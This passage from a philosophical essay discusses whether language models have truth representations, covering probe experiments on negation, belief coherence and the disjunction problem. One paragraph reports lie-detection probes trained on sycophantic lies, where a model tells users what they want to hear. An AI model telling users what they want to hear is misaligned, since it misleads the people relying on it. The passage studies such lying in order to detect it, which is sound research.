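Researchers can also measure coherence from the model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a model's belief in a statement as the probability that it agrees when asked, divided by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If it says "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.2 and something else with 0.2, the strength is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The strength of its belief in the statement's negation should then be 0.25. If that strength is 0.5 instead, the beliefs are incoherent, provided they are beliefs at all.

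Experiments on uniformity have had mixed results. They use a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalized well to both kinds.

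A score of 0 requires as much information as a score of 1, so the early layers must track something. They may track whether the things in a sentence are associated with each other. Paris and France are, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would both get high projections, although the second statement is false. If so, the early state correctly indicates that Paris and France are associated, and it doesn't misrepresent the negated statement. The mistake was to label that state "true".

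*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The later result suggests that success also depends on the layer, so a failure in one layer doesn't show that a model has no state for truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar tests on different types of truth and lying in the model Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the type of data it was trained on. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to other types of truth, and probes trained on another type of lie scored only about 0.28 on them. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. So the model has at least one direction that works across these types, but finding it required examples of each. This is weaker evidence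 for uniformity than a direction that transfers to types the probe was not trained on.

In the same research, probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types of truth much better in models that had not yet had chat training. Fine-tuning therefore changes how these states relate to each other, but this doesn't show that the states now track human beliefs. To test that, researchers would need statements on which the facts and the raters' opinions differ, as in the Kraków case.

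### Representation without the possibility of error

Yetman's four conditions don't require that a state be able to misrepresent. Yetman separates having a representation from using it successfully, since the driver who reads the map upside down has a representation but misuses it. This suggests a reason to leave error out of the conditions, namely that researchers can find out whether a state carries information the system uses before they settle what would make the state wrong.

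But the conditions then leave the disjunction problem open. The network's "horse" state carries information about horses and also about a wider category, which includes both horses and any cows that appear at night. The network could use either information, and the state could play a role in behavior that is robust with respect to both.

### The choice for each position

Realists have to decide whether what a state represents depends on the network's history. If it does, two identical networks can represent different things, and researchers need training records to find out what a state is about. Otherwise, realists have to find the standard of error in how the network works now, which may not settle which of several contents a state has. They could also accept contents that no human word fits. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that training may lead a model to divide up the world in ways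 that people do not, and "horse or cow at night" might be a mild example.

An interpretivist can choose between interpreting a state as "horse" and as "horse or cow at night" by comparing how well each predicts the network's behavior. If they predict it equally well in every situation, then on this view no further fact settles which is correct. If one predicts better in some situations, the interpretivist needs to say which situations count, since the network may never be shown a cow at night again.

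For a deflationist, responding to a cow is a mistake if the state's gloss is "horse", and an engineer building a horse detector has good reason to choose that gloss. The drawback is that the network is wrong only by the engineer's standards. Steve similarly says that a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents only through the people who read it.

Eliminativists can say that one of the network's states caused a bad output without calling the state false, even if changing the state fixes the output. A mechanic can likewise fix an engine by replacing a worn part without thinking that the part was mistaken about anything.
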